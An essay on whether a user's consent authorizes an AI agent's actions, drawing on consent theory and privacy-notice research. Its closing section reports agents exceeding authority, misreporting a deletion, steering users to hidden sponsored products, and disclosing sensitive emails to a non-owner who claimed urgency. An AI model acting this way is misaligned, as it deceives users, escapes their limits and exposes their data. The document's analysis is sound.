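# Can a user's consent authorize what an AI agent does on their behalf?

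## What would it mean for consent to authorize an agent's actions?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a user's task by acting in other systems, for example by making purchases, sending messages or changing files. An agent can buy a ticket to Lisbon, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, which ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

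Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents became able to do much more in late 2025, and they expect agents to compare prices, negotiate terms, manage subscriptions and challenge unfair charges. One of their examples is OpenClaw, an agent that can take over a browser where the user is already logged in and so reach pages that only the user could open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes Claude Cowork as software that performs work for people instead of only answering them, and calls this delegation, meaning that the user transfers to a system the authority to carry out a task. The user is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and the company that builds or runs the agent is the provider.

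When an agent spends a user's money or hands over her passport number, the usual justification is that she agreed. Suppose a user tells an agent to book her a week's holiday by the sea for under $3,000. An hour later, the agent has booked a flight and a hotel for $2,870, making several choices she had never considered. It bought a non-refundable fare because the flexible one would have exceeded the budget, and it declined travel insurance. It gave a booking site her date of birth and passport number, and left a pre-ticked box selected that lets the site share her details with its "partners". It also opened an account in her name with the airline, accepted the airline's terms and stored her card there. Did she authorize these choices?

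### Consent as a power

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, remarks on how odd this is. A surgeon's incision is physically the same with or without the patient's agreement, but without that agreement it is an assault. Philosophers call the ability to change what is permissible in this way a normative power, and *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010) defines normative powers as "powers to create or rescind practical requirements at will". Promising is also a normative power, but Hurd notes that people who promise create obligations for themselves, whereas consent creates rights for others.

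The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined consent by the beliefs behind it. In his 1986 definition, which *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* reproduces, a person consents through any behaviour if she believes that it will change what another person may or must do, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. She need not be aiming at the change. Raz's example is a visitor who sees a notice that everyone entering a park must follow certain rules, and who goes in simply to enjoy the park. A user who clicks "I agree" to get the software is in much the same position, provided she believes that the click changes what the provider may do. If she thinks the screen is just another installation step, she has not consented to anything by Raz's definition.

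*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) describes two views of what consent is. On the mental-state view, a person consents by waiving a claim in her own mind. The behavioural view also requires her to communicate the waiver, or at least try to. A click with no thought behind it is not consent on either view.

Even real consent removes only a particular wrong to the person who gives it, and other wrongs can remain. Renzo opens with a traveller who is late for a flight and borrows a friend's car with the friend's permission. The permission waives the friend's right that the traveller leave the car alone, but taking the car may still be wrong because the friend's family needs it that week and the trip is not important.

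### What makes a yes valid

The standard conditions for valid consent developed in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists capacity to decide, adequate information and voluntariness, and also requires some outward expression of agreement. Without these conditions, a person can say "yes" without authorizing anything. Hurd gives youth, insanity and duress as examples of what deprives consent of its moral force.

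Capacity, or competence, is always relative to a task. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) insist in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that nobody can judge a person incompetent without first asking "to do what?" The holiday user may be able to pick a hotel but not to judge what a clause about "partners" lets a travel site do.

There is no agreed standard for how much information consent requires. Different legal standards have required doctors to disclose what their profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant given her aims. These standards can differ in what they require of the agent in the holiday example. Any reasonable traveller would like to know that a fare is non-refundable, but one whose father is in hospital would want to know it before anything else, and the agent may not know that he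 is ill.

Coerced consent is not voluntary. Most philosophers take coercion to be, roughly, a threat to leave someone seriously worse off unless she consents. Someone can lack good alternatives without being coerced. The Stanford entry gives the example of a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug, and nobody thinks her doctors must withhold it on the grounds that her consent is involuntary. By the same reasoning, a user who accepts one provider's terms because every competitor's are as bad has not been coerced, though some philosophers would say that her consent counts for less.

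The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that silence can be consent, but only when it is a morally significant choice in a clear and noncoercive situation. A user who doesn't object while an agent's progress messages scroll past is not obviously in such a situation.

All these conditions become stricter as the stakes rise. A surgeon owes a patient a detailed explanation before an operation, but a nurse need not give one before a needle prick. Similarly, an agent booking a flight needs no special permission to choose an aisle seat.

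Philosophers disagree about whether a person must understand what she is agreeing to or need only have had the chance to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a competent person who agrees voluntarily must also understand what she is authorizing. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the idea that valid consent has to be an autonomous authorization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several writers consider fair treatment and a real opportunity to decide sufficient. Providers have reason to like the fairness view, since it makes a user who skips clear terms responsible for not understanding them. But it protects providers less than it seems to when the agent makes later choices. The agent had not yet found the non-refundable fare when the user typed her instruction, so she had no opportunity to consider it.

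### Authorization, and consent that satisfies the rules

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of other people's control, intentionally authorizes someone to do something. The second, which they call "effective" consent, is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, regardless of what the person understands or intends.

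A person's own informed decision and legally effective consent can each occur without the other. In one hypothetical case, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after long discussion with doctors and friends. Her decision is well informed and her own, but the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so the hospital has no legally effective consent, and her parents sue. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it had not.

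The second case lacks authorization. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorization from assent with the example of a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child goes along with it but in no sense gives permission. They think patients often submit to doctors in the same way, and some users probably submit to software this way too. Accepting an agent's terms of service is effective consent almost by design, but the user's click doesn't establish whether she has also authorized anything.

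Faden and Beauchamp still see a use for the paperwork, because hospitals and courts need rules that they can monitor and must weigh what is fair and practical to demand. But they judge these rules by how well the rules identify real authorization. Other things being equal, they prefer rules that yield more real authorizations, reject fewer people who did authorize, and accept fewer who did not. They developed this account for medicine and research and keep the term "informed consent" for those fields, though they mention hiring an agent among the everyday acts to which the idea could extend.

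### Agreeing to an act and handing over the choice

A patient who consents to an appendectomy agrees to an act that her surgeon can describe beforehand. The holiday user instead let the agent choose acts that neither of them could specify in advance, and those acts were to count as hers. Authorization in this sense means giving someone else the power to act in one's name. In Faden and Beauchamp's analysis, a person who authorizes something takes responsibility for it and transfers to another her authority to carry it out, and she must understand that she is doing both.

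A person can consent narrowly, to one carefully described procedure, or broadly, under general guidelines. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a physician to make all her medical decisions. According to the Stanford entry, bioethicists mostly disapprove of such open-ended consent, but there are logical limits to how specific consent can be, and delegation is easier to accept when the person can withdraw it at any time. So vagueness alone does not invalidate the holiday instruction. The user needs to understand roughly what sorts of choice she is handing over and how to stop the agent if she dislikes the way it makes them, but not the fare, which she could not have known about.

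The difficulty then moves to scope, the set of acts her authorization covers. A $3,000 ceiling limits the price but settles nothing about accounts, insurance or data. In Kolt's starker example, a user tells an agent to turn an investment of $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, how often it must come back and ask, and whether it may pass work to other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single high-level task can set off cascades of smaller actions across several services and other AI agents, so a user's instruction can leave much of what results from it unspecified.

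The provider partly decides how much room an agent has to act on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats an agent's level as a design choice separate from its capabilities. With the same model and tools, one holiday agent could show the user the fare before buying a ticket, while another could buy the ticket without showing the fare first.

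*Delegation Rights* (2026) would close most of the gap by making authorization explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable. The user would know which data fields the agent exposes, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which need separate confirmation. "Book a holiday for under $3,000" meets almost none of these requirements. But a user who specified all of this would have done much of the booking herself. She wants an agent so that she can leave some details open. Human principals have always wanted the same from human agents, which is why agency law has rules about what an agent may reasonably assume the principal wants.

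### What the yes might change

If her instruction does cover the non-refundable fare, quite different things might follow, and people arguing about consent tend to conflate them.

Her consent might remove her complaint against the provider. If she falls ill and loses the fare, she cannot say that the agent wronged her by buying what she had agreed it might buy. But Faden and Beauchamp pass responsibility to the person who authorizes only on the assumption that the other party acts responsibly and without negligence, so she can still complain if the agent books the wrong month. She can also complain if it picked a hotel because the owner pays the provider a commission, since she gave up a claim about fares but not her claim to honest service.

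Her consent might also bind her to what the agent agreed with somebody else. The airline could then keep her money and hold her to terms she has never seen. In Hurd's vocabulary, this is closer to promising than to consenting, since the agent has taken on obligations for her instead of waiving her rights. A person might well want to let an agent do one but not the other. According to *Anumati* (2026), contracts that electronic agents form under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that most US states have adopted, bind the human principal even if she is unaware of them. She can therefore owe the airline its fee and still have a grievance against the provider whose agent agreed to it.

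Authorizing an agent's actions might also mean making their effects on other people permissible. The user's consent seems unable to do this because, as Renzo stresses, a person can release others only from duties that they owe to her. If the user is travelling with a friend, for example, the agent will also send off the friend's passport number, which only the friend has the right to share.

### The case for letting a yes decide

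The best argument for consent is respect for people's authority over their own affairs. John Stuart Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The holiday user is spending her own money and time off. She could have bought the non-refundable fare herself, skipped the insurance and ticked every box on the airline's site without reading, and nobody would have had the right to stop her. It is hard to see why she should lose that freedom by asking software to make the booking.

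To show why the power to consent matters, Renzo imagines people without it. A neighbour who came in to water the plants would wrong the person who lived there, and a surgeon who operated would wrong the patient. People could carry out even ordinary plans only by being wronged and making wrongdoers of everyone who helped them.

Pattison and colleagues base a principle for agents on the same ground. They argue that a principal exercises an entitlement she already holds through her delegate, who claims no new entitlement. They compare the agent with a surrogate who makes decisions for an incapacitated patient, where blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient. They add that agents could bring ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. Requiring the user to approve every step to protect her autonomy would take away much of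 that help.

There is some evidence that users see it this way too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide latitude on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Afterwards, they regretted unauthorized actions more than incorrect output. A single study of students is weak evidence, but these results are what we would expect if people care about who decides as well as how things turn out.

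A common reply is that people often decide badly. Patients can be biased and ignorant about medicine, and the Stanford entry finds no theory of well-being on which autonomous choice always makes a life go better. This weakens the claim that consent protects people's welfare, but it does little to weaken the claim about authority, because people can decide badly and still have the right to decide.

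A more serious limit is that the argument protects only decisions that really are the user's. Pattison and colleagues accept this. Their principle covers an agent that stays within the scope its user authorized, and they hold that an agent does wrong if it quietly collects training data for its provider. Refusing can also require less than agreeing. In medicine, as the Stanford entry observes, a patient's refusal of an intervention in the body often stands even when the patient lacks the information or the capacity to consent to it. If the same holds for agents, the holiday user can stop her agent at any moment and for any reason, however little she knows about what it is doing. But for the airline account and the data sharing to be her own decisions, she would have needed some idea that she was handing those choices over.

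## Why has notice and consent failed to protect personal data?

The pre-ticked box that let a booking site share the holiday user's details with its "partners" is an example of notice and consent, a practice that has governed personal data for decades. A company discloses what it will do with people's data and treats a click, or even continued use, as their agreement. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1973 US government report on computerized records, whose principles included notice and choice. When the web became commercial in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, preferred this approach to new legislation. It expected people to read privacy policies and choose the sites with the best ones.

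European law sets a stricter standard for consent than most US law, which lets a company treat people as agreeing until they opt out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and to be given through a clear affirmative act. These conditions closely resemble those for valid consent in medicine. Researchers have been able to test quite directly whether these conditions are met, because websites can log what people do before they click.

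### Almost nobody reads the terms

People do not have time to read all the privacy policies they agree to. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) found that the median policy among 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, which a typical adult would need about ten minutes to read. The average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, so reading every site's policy once would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. At the time, people spent only 72 minutes a day online. McDonald and Cranor also timed people skimming a policy for the answer to one simple question, and at that speed the annual total was still 154 hours.

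These totals are rough. McDonald and Cranor had no data on how many sites people visit in a whole year, so they scaled up from monthly figures, and their conclusion gives a total of 201 hours that matches neither of their own estimates. But the argument would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, because a tenth of 244 hours is still about as long as Americans then spent on their federal income tax returns. If a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, a single ten-minute policy may well provide one, but it is hard to argue that fourteen hundred policies do.

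In practice, few people even try to read the terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it.

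Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15. Yet 74% of participants chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency and required users to give up their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

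No court would enforce the clause about the child, so overlooking it would have harmed nobody. The clause about employers was more realistic, but participants overlooked it too. Older people did not do much better. In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". Obar (2016) told Canada's privacy commissioner that most people see notices as a burden they have to get past to reach something else. One participant in the first experiment said it was "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages".

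People ignore even short notices, so length is only part of the problem. Android's permission warnings were a few words each and appeared just before the user installed an app. She could accept all of the app's permissions or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

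The quiz was fairly strict. For full marks, a respondent might need to know that permission to read a calendar does not include permission to edit it. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed a competent if imperfect understanding, and a fifth could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. So a minority uses this kind of notice, but the other users agree to something they have not looked at.

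### Simpler notices

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplifying a privacy notice with recommended techniques, such as clear titles, concrete examples and an easy-to-read font, neither left respondents better informed nor changed their behaviour. The experiment, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, used a fake online survey that purported to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. It asked about risky sexual behaviour, so respondents had good reason to care about privacy. Each saw one of six versions of the notice, which all described the same policy but followed the recommended techniques to different degrees. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that simplification "has been tried for decades and failed".

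The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review for the UK government, is more hopeful. It lists summary tables, icons and explanations that appear when people need them among the promising ways to improve comprehension. These findings may be compatible, since people might understand an icon when a researcher asks them what it means but still ignore it when they are trying to finish a survey or install a game.

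Simple notices also have to leave things out. Since 2021, Apple's App Store has shown privacy "nutrition labels", which summarize each app's data practices in a standard format. Turow and colleagues doubt that any such label can convey how complicated these practices are. They also cite a *Washington Post* spot check that found inaccurate labels within weeks of their introduction.

Even with an accurate and readable notice, many people would lack background knowledge about data practices. In 2022, Turow and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,014 American adults to judge 17 statements about these practices as true or false. Of the respondents, 71% knew that a website can collect information about their behaviour even if they don't register. Only 55% knew that a smart TV can help advertisers send an advertisement to a viewer's phone based on the show she is watching, and 52% knew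 that a company can tell when someone has opened its email without clicking a link. Random guessing would get half of these right, although respondents could also answer that they didn't know. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that people mistake the term "privacy policy" for a promise that the company will protect their privacy.

### How a banner's design changes the answer

The GDPR made websites ask for consent more explicitly, mostly through banners about cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser and often use to track people. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. One banner listed categories of cookies with a box beside each, and the boxes were empty for some visitors and already ticked for others. Utz and colleagues compared their results with about three million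 records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. The table shows how many of the people who submitted a choice accepted every category.

| Where people saw the banner | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German e-commerce site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's 2,000 client sites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

Almost nobody or almost everybody consented to the same request, depending on whether they had to tick the boxes themselves or found them already ticked. The first column is poor evidence of what people want, since most seem to have submitted whatever was already there. When Utz and colleagues offered equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found something similar among American volunteers who installed a browser extension that put randomized banners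 on thousands of websites. With no nudge either way, they accepted all cookies 61% of the time in their ordinary browsing and 65% of the time on sites that the researchers sent them to. People willing to install such an extension may mind tracking less than most, but not everyone who clicks "accept" has been tricked into it.

Many websites have used dark patterns, which are designs that steer or mislead people. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular UK sites that used one of the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met three requirements of EU law: consent took a positive act, refusing everything was as easy as accepting everything, and all the optional boxes started empty. About a third counted something like scrolling, or just visiting the site, as consent, and half had no "reject all" button. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence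 of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, reports a manual check of 300 news sites, which found dark patterns on all but three.

In a separate experiment, Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people in the United States, mostly students, browse as usual while an extension showed them different consent banners. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. A much larger experiment by Farronato and colleagues found that hiding the option reduced the rejection rate by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and 17.8% on assigned sites. Graying out the alternatives to "accept all" raised acceptance by less than 2%. Extra clicks clearly affect choices more than colours do, though the size of the effect probably varies with the people and the sites.

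The GDPR's requirement that consent be specific is the one met least often. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. In the rest, they accepted everything, refused everything or submitted the default.

Hiding the "reject" button exploits people's wish to get on with something else, but it isn't coercion, because it doesn't involve a threat. In a small follow-up survey, Utz and colleagues asked 61 visitors why they had clicked on the banner. Of these, 44 said it annoyed them, and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise. Of the 94 people who explained what they thought declining would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site, although the site did not require consent for access.

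Clicking on a consent banner sometimes changed nothing. Utz and colleagues found that 86% of a sample of 1,000 banners from 2018 offered either no choice or only a confirmation button that had no effect. Nouwens and colleagues summarize work by other researchers, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites recorded consent before the visitor had made any choice.

### Resignation

In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) argue that most Americans hand over personal data because they are resigned to losing control of it. Marketers often argue instead that people have weighed up the exchange and like what they get. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*, more than half of the people surveyed did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. Someone who believes this may accept a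 discount for their data because they think refusing would not protect it.

In their 2023 survey, Turow and colleagues argue that genuine consent requires a person to understand what companies do with her data and to believe that she can do something about it. They find that Americans lack both, so they conclude that "informed consent at scale is a myth".

A person who thinks that refusing is pointless may still be free to refuse, so this belief proves less than has been suggested. But companies treat the click as evidence that the user finds the terms acceptable, and resignation undermines that inference because a resigned user would click anyway.

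### Harms that no single choice reveals

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people could not protect themselves by consenting or refusing case by case, even if they read and understood every notice and every consent banner were honest. There are too many companies to deal with separately, and much of the harm comes from combining data that different companies collected at different times. To weigh the risks of disclosing data, a person would need to know about later uses that nobody may have thought of yet.

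Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases, a fitness app count her steps and a map app store her location. Each record reveals little by itself, but together they might reveal that she is seriously ill if they show a change in what she buys, a drop in how far she walks and a weekly visit to a clinic. It is hard to say when she should have refused, because each disclosure was harmless given what the companies already knew, and she could not have known which companies would later pool their records.

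A person who visits McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 sites in a year would have to consider more than a million pairs of sites to know which combinations of data might hurt her. Each site also shares data with others. Nouwens and colleagues found that sites that listed their outside vendors, mostly trackers, named a median of 315. Where sites described these vendors, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about half an hour of reading, not counting the vendors' own policies.

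Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, raised related problems in 2009. As Turow and colleagues summarize them, a site's policy may not match those of the third parties it shares data with, policies change with little or no warning, and data passes through so many advertising companies that users cannot track it. A person may therefore agree to terms that, a month later, no longer describe what happens to her data.

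Barocas and Nissenbaum added a different objection in a 2014 essay, *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. People who agree to share their data also reveal facts about people who did not. If a few hundred customers tell a shop that they are pregnant, the shop can learn which purchases tend to go with pregnancy and then identify other customers who are probably pregnant but never said so. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". The customers who told the shop could waive only their own claims, so their consent cannot justify what it infers about everyone else, and refusing to share data does little to protect a customer from these inferences.

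The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog sort the failures differently in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019). Consent is unwitting when people do not understand the agreement, the technology or the consequences. It is coerced when people face pressure or would lose too much by refusing. It is incapacitated when people, such as children, cannot validly consent. Richards and Hartzog compare these with a "gold standard" in which parties of equal bargaining power agree knowingly and voluntarily.

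They think consent can still work, and that it works best when people rarely have to give it, can easily imagine what might go wrong and have good reason to take the decision seriously. Surgery meets these conditions. A patient may face an operation only a few times in her life, and she can easily imagine the risks. Cookie banners appear many times a day, and the harms that might follow from accepting them are remote and hard to imagine.

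In his 2013 article, Solove described a dilemma. Consent did not give people meaningful control, but a law that overrode their choices would be paternalistic, since some people do want to share their data. He proposes a way out in *Murky Consent* (2024). He argues that most consent to data use is a fiction, both in the United States, where companies infer it from inaction, and in Europe, where they ask for it expressly. He thinks the law should admit this and treat such consent as something between full consent and none. Solove calls murky consent "consent without magic", a reference to Hurd's description of consent as moral magic.

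Murky consent would give a company only a weak and limited licence to use data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. These duties could protect people just as well without consent. Consent would then be useful only for letting people refuse, and for letting those who want a service accept it without first proving that they understand the terms, whereas companies now take a click to mean much more.

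### Is skipping the notice reasonable?

McDonald and Cranor note that people sensibly skip a privacy policy when they expect that reading it won't be worth the time. For example, someone who spends ten minutes on a policy before reading one recipe has probably wasted her time.

Bambauer (2017) argues in *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?* that mandatory privacy notices rarely affect consumers' material interests, and at best help people with unusual preferences find services that suit them. In her experiment, notices did not frighten people away from products, but they also lacked the marks of a useful disclosure. Participants wanted privacy disclosures, but they also wanted every other disclosure she tested, including one about mercury in vaccines. She concludes that a general wish for information is a poor reason to single out privacy for mandatory disclosure.

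Even if Bambauer is right that people lose little by not reading the terms, that defends users' choice to ignore them, not the use of their clicks as consent. If collecting someone's browsing history without her permission would wrong her, a click on terms she sensibly ignored is a poor way to get that permission. If it would not wrong her, the company did not need her permission. Bambauer leans towards the second view, at least as a description of US law, which does not generally require consent before a company collects browsing data.

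Defenders can also argue that only some people need to read the terms, because a seller who cannot tell careful customers from careless ones has to offer everyone terms that the careful ones will accept. Bakos and colleagues tested this argument for software licences and found one or two readers in a thousand, probably too few to influence a seller's terms. The argument may hold better for phone permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that users like the attentive fifth of their laboratory participants could protect others by complaining in app reviews. But careful customers can object only to what they can see, and the harms that worry Solove come from combinations of data that no single company's terms describe.

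### Choosing once, in the browser

If the problem is that people face too many consent requests, they could decide once and let their browser pass the decision on. In an early attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), websites would publish their policies in a form that software could read, and the browser would check them against the user's wishes. Microsoft built P3P into its browsers, but Nouwens and colleagues report that most website owners found it too complex and that no regulator pushed browser makers to use it. Do Not Track, a simpler signal, told each website that the user did not want to be tracked. Utz and colleagues observe that it also failed, because it depended on websites choosing to respect it.

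The economic case for such a signal is strong. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each banner. They estimate that if every site showed one, the time each user spent on banners would be worth about $4 a week. Browser-level choice would leave users $3.70 a week better off than the best-designed banners. In a May 2026 summary, the researchers put the benefit of browser-level controls at 150% more than that of banning manipulative designs. That advantage is still large, but much smaller than the 2025 figures imply. Participants also preferred a browser-level tool to answering banners on each site, with 62.4% choosing it.

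In the same study, among policies that keep separate banners, the one that left consumers best off presented every option clearly but treated closing the banner as acceptance. This makes sense if most people would accept anyway and the aim is to give as many people as possible what they would have chosen. But 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant refusing. People who close a banner with that belief have not consented, even though treating them as having agreed may suit most of them.

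The law has moved towards browser signals faster in the United States than in Europe. California, Colorado and Connecticut are among the states that require businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal for opting out of the sale or sharing of personal data. Businesses had no such legal duty to honour Do Not Track. From January 1, 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 will also require browser makers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. Businesses may still sell or share data by default, so a person who never finds the setting has not opted out.

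In Europe, websites still need opt-in consent for non-essential cookies, and regulators have punished some of the designs that researchers criticized. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google for putting the refusal option in a second layer of the banner. The EU's Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms, except for practices that the GDPR already covers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that websites let people refuse with one click, wait six months before asking again and eventually respect choices set in their browsers.

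A browser signal addresses repeated consent requests and most manipulative design. It does less about the harms that come from combining data, because a person setting her browser knows no more about future uses than a person facing a banner. It also cannot stop companies from learning about her through other people. The signal may keep her purchases out of a data broker's files, but the broker can still guess a good deal about her from similar customers who left it off. Farronato and colleagues deliberately exclude such effects from their calculations, so their estimates cover only what each user gains or loses from her own choice.

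## Which of these failures carry over to AI agents?

The user of an AI agent asks for the thing she is consenting to, whereas someone who meets a cookie banner usually wants something else, such as a recipe. In the holiday example, the user thought of the trip, set the budget and typed the instruction herself, so her request is much better evidence of what she wants than a click on "accept all". Resignation is also less of a worry, since a user who doesn't want an agent to book her holiday can still book it herself.

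The holiday user also finds out at least part of what happened, because she will see the flight, the hotel and the charge on her card. If the hotel is an hour from the sea, she can tell the agent to change it. A person who accepts tracking cookies, by contrast, never receives a list of the companies that bought her data. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes further controls. A user can let an agent spend up to a set amount and require it to ask before spending more, and many agents let her watch them work in real time.

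Seeing the result protects the user less than one might expect. *Babysitting AI Agents* identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, including agents that exceeded their authority or misreported what they had done, and then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not, so practice may help. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether participants would notice the failures. But they fit the holiday case, where the user would spot the wrong hotel at once but might never learn about the pre-ticked box.

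A dissatisfied user can also switch providers, which she can't do with a data broker she has never heard of. But she can only leave over failures she knows about. She may also find a new agent less useful at first, because, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes, agents owe much of their usefulness to what they remember about a user.

### What nobody can list in advance

Even a company with a long, vague privacy policy could in principle write down what it does with people's data, but an agent's provider cannot write down what the agent will do, because the model chooses each step in response to what it finds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "triage these tickets", an instruction from which the model has to infer a whole chain of operations. Some agents can also look up new services while they work, so the user may end up dealing with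 a company that neither she nor the provider had in mind. Providers may be tempted to cover all this with very general terms, and the ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new data protection risks of agents.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. It offers expert judgement, not measurements, but it explains well why a single request for consent is a poor fit for a long task. Most consent mechanisms assume that a person agrees to an action, the company performs it, and nothing more happens. An agent may try something, fail and try something else. If it gives a user's address to one restaurant and the booking falls through, that restaurant still has her address when the agent tries another, even if she would have preferred to deal only with the second.

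An agent can also combine permissions that were granted separately. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent with permission to read a company's customer records and separate permission to write to its marketing platform. If the agent moves data from one to the other, it uses the data in a way no customer agreed to. This is Solove's problem of harms that no single choice reveals, but here one agent can combine the data within a single task, without companies having to pool their records.

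### Who tells the user what happened

Most of what a user knows about a task comes from the agent that did it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) collects cases in which what the agent reported was wrong. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a memory file, and they were still in the text of the current session. Agents are also bad at predicting what a task will cost. The price depends on how much text the model processes, which can vary thirtyfold between attempts at the same coding task.

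The provider's interests can affect these reports too. In a test of 23 language models that Cheong and colleagues cite, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and models also hid the sponsorship. A manipulative agent could affect which hotel a person gets and whether she hears about the cheaper one, whereas a manipulative cookie banner affects whether she agrees to tracking.

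Outsiders can also interfere. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, and they can mistake text in them for instructions, a weakness that attackers exploit through prompt injection. In another case that Cheong and colleagues describe, agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. The owner's consent plainly did not cover this, but her consent had no effect on what the agents did.

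An AI agent can lose even a clear restriction. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* recounts how a user named Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent's memory system dropped that instruction.

### Revoking permission partway

Suppose the holiday user changes her mind after her agent has asked a second agent to find a hotel. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that the second agent may carry on as if it still had permission, and that sites may already have stored her data. A human assistant who learned that their authority had ended would normally stop, but the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* points out that an agent does not stop if it has no way to refer the problem to someone else.

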